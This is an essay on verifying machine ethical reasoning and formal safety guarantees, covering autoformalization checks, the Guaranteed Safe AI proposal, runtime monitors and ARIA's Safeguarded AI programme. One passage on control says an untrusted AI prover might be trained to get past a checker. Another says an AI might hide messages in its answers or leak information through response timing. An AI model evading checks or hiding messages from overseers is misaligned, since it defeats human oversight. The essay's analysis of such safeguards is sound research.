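ARc can send its objections back to the chatbot, which then rewrites its answer. On the main test set, allowing up to ten rewrites raised the share of answers that ARc approved from 10.5% to 23.6%. The panel of three language models then judged the final answers. It rejected more than two in five of the answers ARc had approved, or about 10% of all cases. The panel makes mistakes too, so some of these approvals were probably right. But the disagreement is frequent enough to suggest that a checker's approval is less informative when an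 answer has been rewritten until it passes, as with Logic-Explainer.

### Checks on the translation

The 2026 survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* calls checking the meaning of a translation "an open challenge". Solvers give rigorous but partial feedback, while language models can assess the whole meaning but offer no guarantee. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) combines the two in a system that turns written instructions for AI agents into enforceable rules. A parser rejects rules that are malformed, contradictory or vacuous, and a language model compares the remaining rules with the original text. The hospital formulas would pass a check like the parser's because they are well formed, consistent and not vacuous, so detecting the lost detail would depend entirely on the language model.

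Comparing several translations helps with careless errors. ARc made 27 wrong approvals with one translation per answer and 10 when three translations had to agree, though its correct approvals also fell from 317 to 169. The comparison works best when the translators make different mistakes. In the hospital case, if the policy's vocabulary contains only $\text{agreed}$, three models may all write $\text{agreed}$ for Tom's consent and so agree on the wrong formula. Models trained on largely the same text may also share a misreading even when each can choose its own vocabulary.

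In another check, a language model formalizes a rule, translates the formula back into English without seeing the original, and formalizes that English again. A solver then determines whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a language model tries to identify which step went wrong, and the system redoes that step. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested this method independently of ARc in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from two Texas legal codes.

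Even after repair, rules that failed the equivalence check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. The check therefore helps identify rules whose meaning has changed. However, a smaller language model measured this change by comparing the original English with the back-translation, so the result is not an error rate against human judgement.

Amrollahi and colleagues point out that both formulas can have the same wrong meaning. In Tom's case, for example, a model might turn the hospital formulas back into "If the patient has agreed, staff may tell relatives the diagnosis; otherwise they may not." This is almost the original policy, and formalizing it again would probably give the same formulas. The Texas experiment also gave the model a fixed vocabulary at every step, so a distinction missing from that vocabulary would be missing from both formulas. *Faithful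 Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also cautions that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign that the first translation was correct.

People can catch errors that the models share, if they can see them. A reviewer who reads "if the patient has agreed, staff may tell the relative" may well assume, without noticing, that the patient agreed to tell that particular relative. A list of what the rule permits, including "staff may tell the daughter because the patient agreed to tell the wife", makes the mistake hard to miss. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) found evidence for this approach in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, a study of rules about who may use which files and services in a cloud system. With a tool that summarizes the requests a policy allows, reviewers correctly judged 93% of policy changes on the hardest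 part of the task, up from 39%. ARc can similarly generate test cases from its formulas for people to inspect.

Accuracy on a final task is a weaker check because a wrong formula can still give the correct verdict, as Singh's definition of well-formedness did for lying. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2025) translates arguments into logic to detect fallacies, and its F1 scores of 78% and 80% on two datasets measure only the verdicts. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites recent work on a learned checker for mistranslations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

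### Principles that ask factual questions

Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson propose a different division of labour in *Taking Principles Seriously*. People write the ethical principles in logic. The system derives a test proposition from each principle and a proposed plan, and machine learning helps determine whether that proposition is true. This is meant to keep learned components from deciding what is right. A system that learns ethics from behaviour may also learn people's prejudices, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when it learned from Twitter users and soon repeated their racist remarks. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson argue that training on the opinions of professional ethicists would not solve the problem, because research has found bias in those too.

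In their ambulance example, the plan is to use the siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip. Write $C(x)$ for "an ambulance under $x$'s control would arrive sooner with siren and lights" and $A(x)$ for "$x$ uses them". The principle of generalization requires that

$$\Diamond_a P\big(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\big).$$

Here $\Diamond_a$ means "agent $a$ can rationally believe that", $P$ means "it is physically possible that", and $\Rightarrow_x$ means that $x$ takes the reason to justify the act. The formula expresses the proposition that sirens could still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip, emergency or not. If data show that other drivers would then ignore the sirens, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical.

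This prevents a learned component from introducing a new moral principle. The component remains in the trusted base because a bad prediction about drivers can still produce a wrong verdict, but an engineer can check that factual prediction without settling a moral question.

However, the evidence shows what would probably happen, while the formula depends on what could happen. In another example, someone plans to steal from a shop whenever they want something on display and can get away with it. A survey might show that nearly all shop owners would install security if everyone did this, but it is physically possible for them to put up with the thefts.

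Kim and colleagues rely on this difference when they discuss a pedestrian who runs in front of a car that another driver is following closely. They argue that braking does not violate the following driver's autonomy because it is possible that no crash will result, "even if this is improbable". By that standard, the thief's plan should apparently pass too. To reject the theft but permit the braking, the system needs a rule for how unlikely something must be before nobody can rationally believe it possible. Someone has to choose that rule, and it can decide both cases.

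Kim and colleagues' utilitarian principle also needs more than facts. Whether a driver may pull into traffic without waiting for a gap depends partly on what other drivers expect, which a survey can establish. It also depends on how much a saved minute is worth compared with an injury. Kim and colleagues hold that utility is what a rational agent is committed to valuing, which can differ from what people happen to value. If a designer has a model learn these values from people's choices, some of the moral judgments will come from the model, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

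*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) divides the work in a similar way, though not for ethics. The language model evaluates only simple statements and can return that there is no evidence for or against one, and the logic combines the answers. A person or another model still has to translate each symbol into an English question, and asking whether "the patient has agreed" would reintroduce the hospital's error.

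### Models that judge directly

Anyone who relies on Delphi, the neural network from the opening section, has to trust the whole model. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They took the judgements from existing datasets and kept the crowdworkers' labels.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that many of Delphi's judgements are not moral ones. Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone who is allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and tells a Mormon not to drink coffee, which reflects a religious rule. If Delphi gave a wrong verdict about soy milk, the fault could be in its information about allergies, its moral standards or its interpretation of the question, and nobody could inspect these separately.

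Current language models also produce explanations for their verdicts. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) introduces MoralLens, which sorts the reasons in these explanations into 16 kinds, some about consequences and others about duties. This shows which considerations appear in an explanation but not whether they are the right ones, and the paper notes that moral reasoning, unlike mathematics, has no objective answers to check against. A stated reason also doesn't work like a premise in a proof, because a model's written explanation may leave out whatever produced its answer. In HERA, by contrast, a person can change one value, run the formula again and see whether the verdict depends on it.

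Logic can still test such a model for consistency. In one example, *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) asks a model about telling the truth to a mother with late-stage dementia. One prompt stresses the universal duty to be truthful, and another stresses the duty to protect a vulnerable person. The paper then translates both answers into modal logic and looks for contradictions. If two answers really contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and this can be established without knowing the correct answer.

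This test depends on translation too. One of the model's answers describes the situation as "complex and nuanced", which has no obvious counterpart in logic. "You should tell her the truth" and "you should protect her from distress" are consistent without the added premise that the truth would distress her. If the translator adds this premise and it is missing from the model's answers, the contradiction comes from the translation.

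## Proofs about a world model: the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Winfield's consequence engine predicted outcomes ten seconds ahead in a laboratory arena, and nobody had proved that its predictions were right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a much larger design that also depends on predicted outcomes. Before an AI system drives a car or orders a strand of DNA, a program would have to prove that the consequences are acceptable. The proposal comes from AI safety research and aims to prevent harm, so it does not cover moral verdicts in general. Even so, its safety specification takes the place of the ethical axiom, and its world model takes the place of the background knowledge and the situation description.

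### Three parts and a number

The world model answers the question of what may happen if the system does a given act. Formally it is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)),$$

where $S$ is the set of states of the world, $A$ the acts and $O$ the things the system can observe. $\Delta$ stands for probability distributions and $\mathcal{P}$ for sets, so the model returns a set of distributions. A fair die needs only one distribution, but a die with an unknown bias needs a set.

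The safety specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy (the system's way of choosing acts). The number might be the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the system may run if the result lies in a range that people have declared permissible.

A hypothetical delivery robot drives along a hospital corridor at 1 metre per second. Every half second, a neural network chooses whether to keep driving or brake to a stop. The specification is that the robot must be standing still whenever a person touches it. Under the world model, people move at no more than 1.5 metres per second, in any direction, and the brakes reduce the robot's speed by 1 metre per second every second.

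This model treats people as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check, and does not predict where anyone will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach because they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and intelligible.

### A certificate from an untrusted prover

Finding a proof can take a long search, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to do it. Suppose an AI prover offers this inequality as its certificate for the corridor robot, where $g$ is the gap to the nearest person in metres and $v$ is the robot's speed:

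$$g \ge \frac{v^2}{2} + 1.5\,v.$$

The right-hand side is the distance that the robot and a person walking straight at it can cover before the robot stops. A checker has to confirm the following:

1. The inequality is true at the start.
2. No permitted act makes it false. While the robot brakes, the gap never shrinks faster than the right-hand side. To keep driving for another half second, the robot needs a gap of at least 3.25 metres, because 1.25 metres may disappear before the next choice and the robot then needs 2 metres to stop.
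3. If the inequality is true and the gap is zero, the speed is zero.

Together these steps prove that the specification holds in every future the model allows. They use only school algebra, no matter how the prover found the inequality. If the prover had left out people's movement and produced $g \ge v^2/2$, the second step would have failed and the checker would have rejected the certificate.

The prover therefore stays outside the trusted base, and so does the neural network if a gate replaces any forbidden choice with braking. The trusted base still includes the checker, the world model, the specification, the gate and the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues say the checker can be a few hundred lines of code. If developers train the prover to get past the checker, that code has to be very good, as the Lean bugs of 2026 showed.

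### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked as intended.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the program | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges rely on their intuitions |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
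| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for a few properties that are easy to formalize |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logical formulas in which neural networks connect some terms to the world |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formulas assembled from parts that AI wrote and people audited |
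| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context |

The verifier has its own scale, which runs from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. The levels in between include various kinds of testing and, at level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong.

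A Level 7 specification would provide the most safety if it worked as intended, but it would also add the most room for error to the trusted base. The corridor rule, at Level 3, covers very little, but a nurse could read it and object to it.

Even a short specification can contain a large moral judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm, which they call a starting point. An act causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and another act would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a robot withholds a painkiller and the patient's outcome is worth 0.4, when giving the drug would have made it 0.8. The robot has harmed the patient if the default is 0.5, but not if it is 0.3. The default comes with the model, so whoever sets it decides how good an outcome the patient was owed.

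### Proofs stop at the edge of the model

A valid certificate shows that the robot is safe in the modelled corridor, but the model may leave out something in the real corridor, such as a child who runs. This gap is Dickson's main objection to the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His example of what proofs can achieve is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers verified its onboard software against internal bugs but proved nothing about the physical process of landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so a perfect proof of the software would leave the other 80%.

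He expects living things to be much harder to model than a landing. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Models also need data about the starting state, and a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. For a chatbot that must not misinform anyone, it isn't clear whose minds the model should include, since a user can post its answers anywhere.

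Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to show that an AI system is safe, nobody can ensure its safety by other means either. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be working in a predictable world. I find the second argument weaker than it looks because, although it suggests that good enough models can exist, the AI's own model might be a Level 1 black box, which people could not audit.

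Another reply is that the guarantee can include the uncertainty. Dickson says that advocates mostly hope for failure rates of 0%, and Martinez Suñe answers that the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that is proven safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least

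$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

The corridor robot takes 172,800 half-second steps a day. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the formula guarantees a probability of about 84% for a safe day and less than 1% for a safe month. The true probabilities may be much higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to an accident. But someone has to supply $\epsilon$, which then becomes part of the trusted base, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure a probability as small as one in a million for the behaviour of hospital visitors.

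Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest guaranteeing safety for a limited time and then verifying the system again. Verifying the robot every morning would help if the check used new evidence about whether the model was still right. Without such evidence, thirty daily guarantees of 84% multiply to the same figure for the month.

### Testing the replies on a virus

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the fullest defence of the proposal against Dickson. Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that a model can be vague as long as it is true. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact figure is still accurate, and may be enough for a safety proof. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and some things that cannot. Ammann also restricts the proposal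 to areas with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, and does not consider it promising for chatbots.

Her hardest example is a DNA sequence that might encode a virus. Dickson thinks that predicting its effects would require simulating a whole body. Ammann answers that one can check whether the virus can enter a human cell at all. The model would determine whether any protein of the virus can interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

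This answers the point about 36 trillion cells, because the model needs only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The approach is sound only if the list of ways into a cell is complete. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so a model that compared proteins without their sugars could miss them. The list of human proteins must also be complete, including rare variants, and the prediction for each pair must never miss a real interaction.

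A cautious model can also reject harmless viruses. In a hypothetical case with 10 viral proteins and 5,000 human ones, there are 50,000 pairs. If the model raises a false alarm for one harmless pair in 10,000, independently each time, fewer than one harmless virus in a hundred will pass.

The specification has also become narrower. A harmful sequence that cannot enter a cell by itself would pass Ammann's test, but Dickson notes that someone could insert it directly into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals need "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and Ammann agrees that her scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

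Steve Omohundro, another of the authors, offers a simpler version in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list permitted sequences, and a "gatekeeper" in front of the DNA synthesizer would let through only those. The board's judgement about each sequence then replaces the machine's model of the human body in the trusted base, and new sequences have to wait for the board. Omohundro says the authors never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. However, their paper describes an AI agent that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a bound.

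The bounded-domain reply helps least when the danger involves people. One reader asked Ammann for a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Her post does propose a defence against an AI that hides messages in its answers by requiring a proof that the correct answer is unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it communicates at most one bit. Another reader pointed out that the time the AI takes to answer could convey more information.

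### Checking the model while the robot runs

Nobody has to decide in advance whether a model is right if the robot can find out in time. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, turns a verified model into a test that the machine runs as it operates. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) writes the original safety proof as

$$A \to [\alpha^*]\,S.$$

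Here $\alpha$ is one round of the model, in which the controller chooses an action and the physical world then changes. The formula means that if the starting conditions $A$ hold, then the safety condition $S$ holds after every possible series of rounds. The run-time test comes from a different formula, $\langle\alpha\rangle\Upsilon^{+}$, which means that at least one round of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. If none does, something has happened that the model rules out. ModelPlex converts $\langle\alpha\rangle\Upsilon^{+}$ into ordinary arithmetic and proves the conversion correct.

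The corridor robot's monitor checks that the person has moved at most 0.75 metres in the last half second and that the robot drove on only if the gap was at least 3.25 metres. If either check fails, the robot brakes. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), such monitors also safeguard the decisions of an unverified controller, so ModelPlex can supply the gate that keeps the neural network outside the trusted base.

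Now someone runs at the robot at 3 metres per second from 8 metres away. Between them they close 2 metres every half second.

| Time | Gap | Without the test of the person's speed | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 m | Drives on | Drives on |
| 0.5 s | 6 m | Drives on | The person has moved 1.5 m, so the robot brakes |
| 1 s | 4 m | Drives on | Still braking |
| 1.5 s | 2 m or more | Brakes, but is still moving at nearly half speed when they collide | Has stopped, with 2.5 m to spare |

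Instead of assuming that nobody exceeds 1.5 metres per second, the proof now makes the weaker assumption that nobody starts running when already close to the robot. If the person walks until the gap is 4 metres and then runs, the robot detects this when the gap is 2 metres, and they collide as before.

The tracker was already in the trusted base because the robot relied on it to measure the gap, but now it must also measure small movements correctly. If it smooths its readings, a runner may look like a walker. An error of 20 centimetres may stop the robot for someone walking at a permitted pace. The comparison code is now in the base too, although ModelPlex's proof covers its derivation.

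So does the fallback. Braking has to be safe wherever the robot is, and stopping in front of a fire door may not be. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about a self-driving car, which nobody can switch off safely in traffic, and they want a trustworthy backup system to take over. The robot's fallback also relies on the model's description of the brakes. On a wet floor, they may be half as strong as the model assumes, and the robot will detect this only when it is already braking.

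Ammann describes pairing such a backup with a more capable controller. The proof then has to show only that, over the next step or two, the backup could still bring the system to safety, as the 3.25-metre rule does. It does not have to cover the capable controller's behaviour for the whole day. This short proof is useful only if the backup works.

One commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, welcomed run-time monitoring but thought it "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That seems to me too hasty, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. But the comment is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed".

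### What ARIA has built and dropped

Dalrymple also led an attempt to build the tools through the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has £59 million in funding and has run since mid-2024. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

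Much of that plan has changed. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would not fund a team to train specialized AI for the work, because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the skills anyway. The £18 million went to software for modelling and proof instead. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. In the programme's revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as an adviser, judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

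Projects from the first round continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The models are useful groundwork for a world model, but still some way from an AI system with a proven bound on missed deliveries.

The programme now puts cybersecurity first. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the open internet. The world model for a firewall can be much smaller, since it has to cover only the data that may arrive and what an attacker can do. A proof about the firewall would not cover an operator who gives away a password. The verified seL4 kernel has already withstood sustained attacks in tests that included a manned helicopter.

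Ammann's thesis says that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which is close to the vocabulary of computer security. The programme is therefore also funding tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It lists as unsolved Dickson's question of how an outsider can know that a proof is about the machine in front of them. Ammann's earlier answer was to combine cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware, which would add both to the trusted base. A funding call that closed in July 2026 asked some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

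## Whether rule-based designs have less to trust

A proof about a world model is only as reliable as the model, so designers have a reason to prefer an ethical theory that needs only a small one. Singh argues that Kant's is such a theory. A consequentialist system needs information about the act, its circumstances, and the state of the world afterwards. Even if its designers ignore consequences beyond some point, judging a single consequence takes data from before and after the event, and the amount of data grows with the number of people the act affects. A Kantian system examines only the maxim, whose length does not depend on how many people the act affects.

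Singh adds that building a Kantian system requires settling fewer disputes. Consequentialists disagree about which consequences matter, what makes them good and how to add them up across people, while Singh thinks Kantians mostly agree on what the Formula of Universal Law means. Whoever prepares a case for the system also has simpler features to consider. Singh offers these points as reasons to automate Kant's ethics first, not as evidence that Kant was right, and accepts that another theory may work better in a system ready for practical use.

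### Predicting a world where everyone does it

Singh writes that evaluating a maxim "merely" requires analysing the hypothetical world in which everyone adopts it. This means predicting how a whole society would behave, usually under conditions that have never existed. The lying proof relies on such a prediction about the convention of trust, but that prediction is easy, so the task looks less demanding than it usually is.

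A rule-based design can have a much larger trusted computing base than one that judges outcomes. Suppose Ann's maxim is "When I am late for work, I will take the back road to get there sooner", and the back road jams at 200 cars an hour. If 150 drivers an hour are late on a typical morning, the maxim passes Korsgaard's version of Kant's test, because the road still saves time when all of them use it. If 600 are late, the maxim fails. A system that judged Ann's single trip by its outcome would need only this morning's traffic. However short the maxim, a Kantian system has to predict what would happen if everyone acted on it, which here means predicting how all the late drivers would affect the road.

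Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, finds a similar pattern in the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like others to treat them. In the simplest version, the agent checks each act against its own preferences, so two acts and five preferences require ten checks. But this version would stop a judge from sending anyone to prison, because the judge would not want to be imprisoned. A better version checks each act against the preferences of everyone else. For two acts, five preferences and 8 billion people, that requires 80 billion checks, which a computer could do quickly. The hard part is finding out what the 8 billion people prefer and how each act would affect them.

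Singh could answer that Kant's test depends on whether the maxim's goal would still come about, not on preferences, and that one generalization about trust may settle this for every lie. I think this is right for lies and false promises, where universal adoption so plainly destroys the practice that no counting is needed. It does not help with the back road, where the answer depends on the numbers.

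In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) tells a fable about the same difficulty. A robot called KantBot acts instantly on stored duties. It jumps into a river to save a child, but it ruins surprise parties because it refuses to lie. After its makers upgrade it to test its own maxims as universal laws, it has to consider what kinds of beings the laws would apply to, and it becomes as slow as Benthamizer, the town's utilitarian robot. Benthamizer speeds up after its makers give it rules. The fable is not evidence, but it illustrates the difference between following a rule someone has already justified and working out whether a rule is justified.

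### Rules whose terms need evidence

A robot that only follows stored rules does not have to universalize anything. Stenseke points out that a rule of the form "if the input is X, do Y" can take the same short time however complicated the world is. This works only if the input really is a case of X and Y is appropriate in every case of X. The robot also needs a stored response for every possible input.

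The evidence needed for the first condition depends on the rule's wording. A system can apply "Never assert what you believe to be false" with little more than its own beliefs, but it needs predictions to apply "Do not harm others." For a self-driving car, avoiding harm largely means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could cause harm in a practically unlimited number of ways. Briggs's robot had to predict where towers would fall before it could obey a rule about towers. A prohibition on harm therefore requires a world model, though perhaps a smaller one than a full comparison of outcomes would.

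Stenseke notes that legislators often leave laws vague on purpose, so that courts can interpret them as new cases arise. People manage with vague rules partly because they have this help, but a machine that applies such a law by itself has to interpret the law as well as follow it. Someone could try to settle all the cases in advance, but Stenseke expects the knowledge required to be "unfathomably vast" and highly contentious.

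### What the complexity results measure

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows as the input gets larger. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a tractable method, and most experts believe that none exists. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still. Stenseke collects results for both kinds of design:

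| Design | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence-based | Choose the best single act | Grows in step with the number of acts |
| | Choose the best plan of at most two acts | Grows with the square of that number |
| | Choose the best plan of any length | Roughly doubles with each extra act, and grows faster if order matters |
| | Work out a probability in an arbitrary causal network | NP-hard, even approximately |
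| | Check a plan by the utilitarian standard | PSPACE-complete |
| Rule-based | Check a plan against duties about acts or goals | Grows in step with the input |
| | Check a plan against principles of avoiding harm | co-NP-complete, so probably intractable |
| | Determine whether a formula holds in every model, in several common modal logics | PSPACE-complete |
| | Find a stable set of strategies that maximizes everyone's total benefit | NP-hard |

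With ten available acts, each used at most once, there are 1,023 possible plans if order makes no difference and 9,864,100 if it does. With 30 acts, there are over a billion even if order makes no difference. Searching through the plans is difficult even if an "oracle" supplies the value of each one, so that no consequences have to be predicted.

The results for checking plans, from a study by Lindner's group, are the best support in the table for Singh's side. A program can check duties about acts by testing whether each act in the plan is acceptable, but to check the utilitarian standard it has to show that no better plan exists. The result that duties are easy to check assumes that somebody has already labelled the acts as good or bad. When the principle is to avoid harm, the program has to trace harm through the plan, which makes the problem hard again.

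The stable strategies in the last row matter because they resemble universal laws. If everyone adopts them, nobody gains by switching, and a moral community would want the set that benefits people most. Rule-based verdicts can also depend on what people believe about each other's beliefs, as in the case of the murderer at the door. Stenseke describes one method that handles such beliefs by simulating other agents, who in turn simulate others. With four models of other agents and four levels of belief, it has to solve 256 planning problems, each PSPACE-complete.

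All these results concern the worst case as inputs grow without limit, and most concern exact answers. They also assume that the ethical problem comes with well-defined inputs and goals. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but acknowledges that intractability may not matter when inputs stay small. For example, a bystander at a trolley switch has only two options, which any computer can compare.

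The results also measure how much computation a program needs, not whether its verdicts are right. A fast program with a false premise can still give the wrong verdict. Complexity affects the trusted base indirectly, through the shortcuts that designers take. A designer who cannot compute probabilities in an arbitrary causal network might allow each event only a few causes, which can make the problem tractable. The verdict then depends on whether real events have so few causes, and Stenseke warns that nothing guarantees this. A stored rule is also a shortcut, and somebody has to trust that it gives the right answer in cases its author did not consider.

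### Four ways to have less to trust

Singh conflates four measures of how much a system has to trust: how many facts it uses, how disputed they are, how easily a person can inspect them, and how badly an error in one of them damages the verdict. These measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders, as these invented examples show.

| What the system trusts | Number | Disputed? | Easy to inspect? | Damage from one error |
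|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of drugs and their families | 2,000 entries | Hardly | Each entry is, but the list takes days | Can let through a fatal dose |
| The value of a saved minute compared with an injury | 1 | Very | Yes | Can reverse many verdicts |
| The circumstances to include in a maxim | A few per case | Often | Yes, once someone has written them down | Can reverse that case's verdict |
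| The weights of a neural network that predicts how people move | Millions | Not individually | No | Usually very little |

The drug list looks far worse than the value of a minute if we only count entries, but a hospital would probably find the list easier to defend. The neural network has the most entries, and an error in one of them does the least damage, but nobody can read the entries to find which are wrong.

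Singh's system is the easiest to inspect, since a reader can read the assumptions of the proof about lying in a minute. Errors can still go unnoticed, as the misplaced "not" in the definition of well-formedness showed.

Singh is probably right that consequentialists have more disputed choices to make. Stenseke lists some of them: whether to count pleasure, suffering or satisfied preferences, whether to count effects for minutes or for years, and whether to include one community or every sentient being. But Kantians have open disputes too, including how the formulations of the categorical imperative are equivalent and what role the autonomous will plays. They also disagree about how to word maxims, and the wording can decide the verdict. A robot that steers people away from a hole, meanwhile, relies on predictions hardly anyone would dispute.

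### Two hundred premises and two hundred estimates

The number of facts matters most in a strict deduction, where every premise has to be true for the proof to support the verdict. If a deduction needs $n$ independent premises and each is true with probability 0.99, all of them are true with probability $0.99^n$:

$$0.99^{5} \approx 0.95 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

Each premise in the longer deduction would need to be about 99.97% reliable to bring the deduction's reliability up to 0.95. If Kant's test needs five facts and its rival needs 200, Kant's test seems to have a decisive advantage.

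However, the relevant $n$ is the number of premises used in the proof. A hospital system may store 2,000 facts about drugs and use only five to prove a prohibition, in which case the probability that all the premises used are true is 0.95. But if the system permits whatever it cannot prove forbidden, it relies on the whole list being complete. The calculation also assumes that errors in the premises are independent. If all 200 premises come from one database that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the probability that they are all true is 0.99 rather than 0.13. A false premise can also lead to a true verdict by luck, so 0.13 is a lower bound on the probability that the verdict is true.

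A consequence-based system does not normally use its 200 facts this way. It combines them into an estimate for each act and compares the estimates. Suppose that one act is really better than another by 10 points and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2+5^2}\approx 7.1$, and the system ranks the acts wrongly with probability

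$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-10}{7.1}\right) \approx 0.08,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

Each of these estimates could be the sum of 200 figures with independent errors of about 0.35 points each. Almost none of the figures would be exactly right, but the ranking would still be correct 92% of the time, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel and the remainder changes the verdict only if it exceeds the gap between the acts. A deduction has no such margin, so a proof that relies on a wrong answer about whether amoxicillin is a penicillin gives no support to its conclusion. The altered trolley entries in HERA fit this pattern, since the utilitarian verdict stayed the same under most of the changes and the double effect verdict stayed the same under only one.

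Outcome comparisons also tend to make their mistakes when little is at stake, whereas false premises in a rule-based design are no less likely when the stakes are high. If two acts differ by only 1 point, the same errors produce the wrong ranking about 44% of the time, but choosing the worse act then loses only 1 point.

The tolerance disappears if the errors are all in the same direction. An overestimate of 0.35 in each of the 200 figures for one act adds 70 points, seven times the gap. Overestimating both acts equally would leave the gap unchanged.

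Rule-based designs, too, can gain some tolerance for error through redundancy. If two independent arguments, each with five premises, both show that the robot must not give a drug, at least one of them has only true premises with probability 0.998. A rule about a quantity can also leave a margin, so a robot moving well below its speed limit still complies if its speed estimate is slightly off.

### When the harm is rare and large

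The calculation with normally distributed errors assumes that big errors almost never happen. That assumption fails for rare disasters, because a tiny error in the estimated probability can cause a huge error in the estimated value.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route or a slow one. Leaving disasters aside, the fast route is better by 11 points. The robot's world model estimates a one-in-a-million chance that the fast route leads to a disaster, which would lose a million points. That risk takes off 1 point and leaves the fast route ahead by 10. If the true chance is one in 50,000, the risk takes off 20 points and the fast route is worse by 9. The model's estimate was wrong by only 0.000019. Testing would probably not reveal the mistake, since 1,000 trial runs would contain no disaster 98% of the time.

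A rule that forbids the fast route does better here, because the robot can follow it without estimating the probability. The rule's author needs to know only that the probability is above 11 in a million, the point where the two routes are equally good. If the author is wrong, the robot loses at most 11 points a trip. I find this a better argument for rules than Singh's, though it is about outcomes. It resembles rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules that produce the best results. The knowledge is still necessary, but people can gather and debate it before the robot has to act.

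### True facts and the wrong axiom

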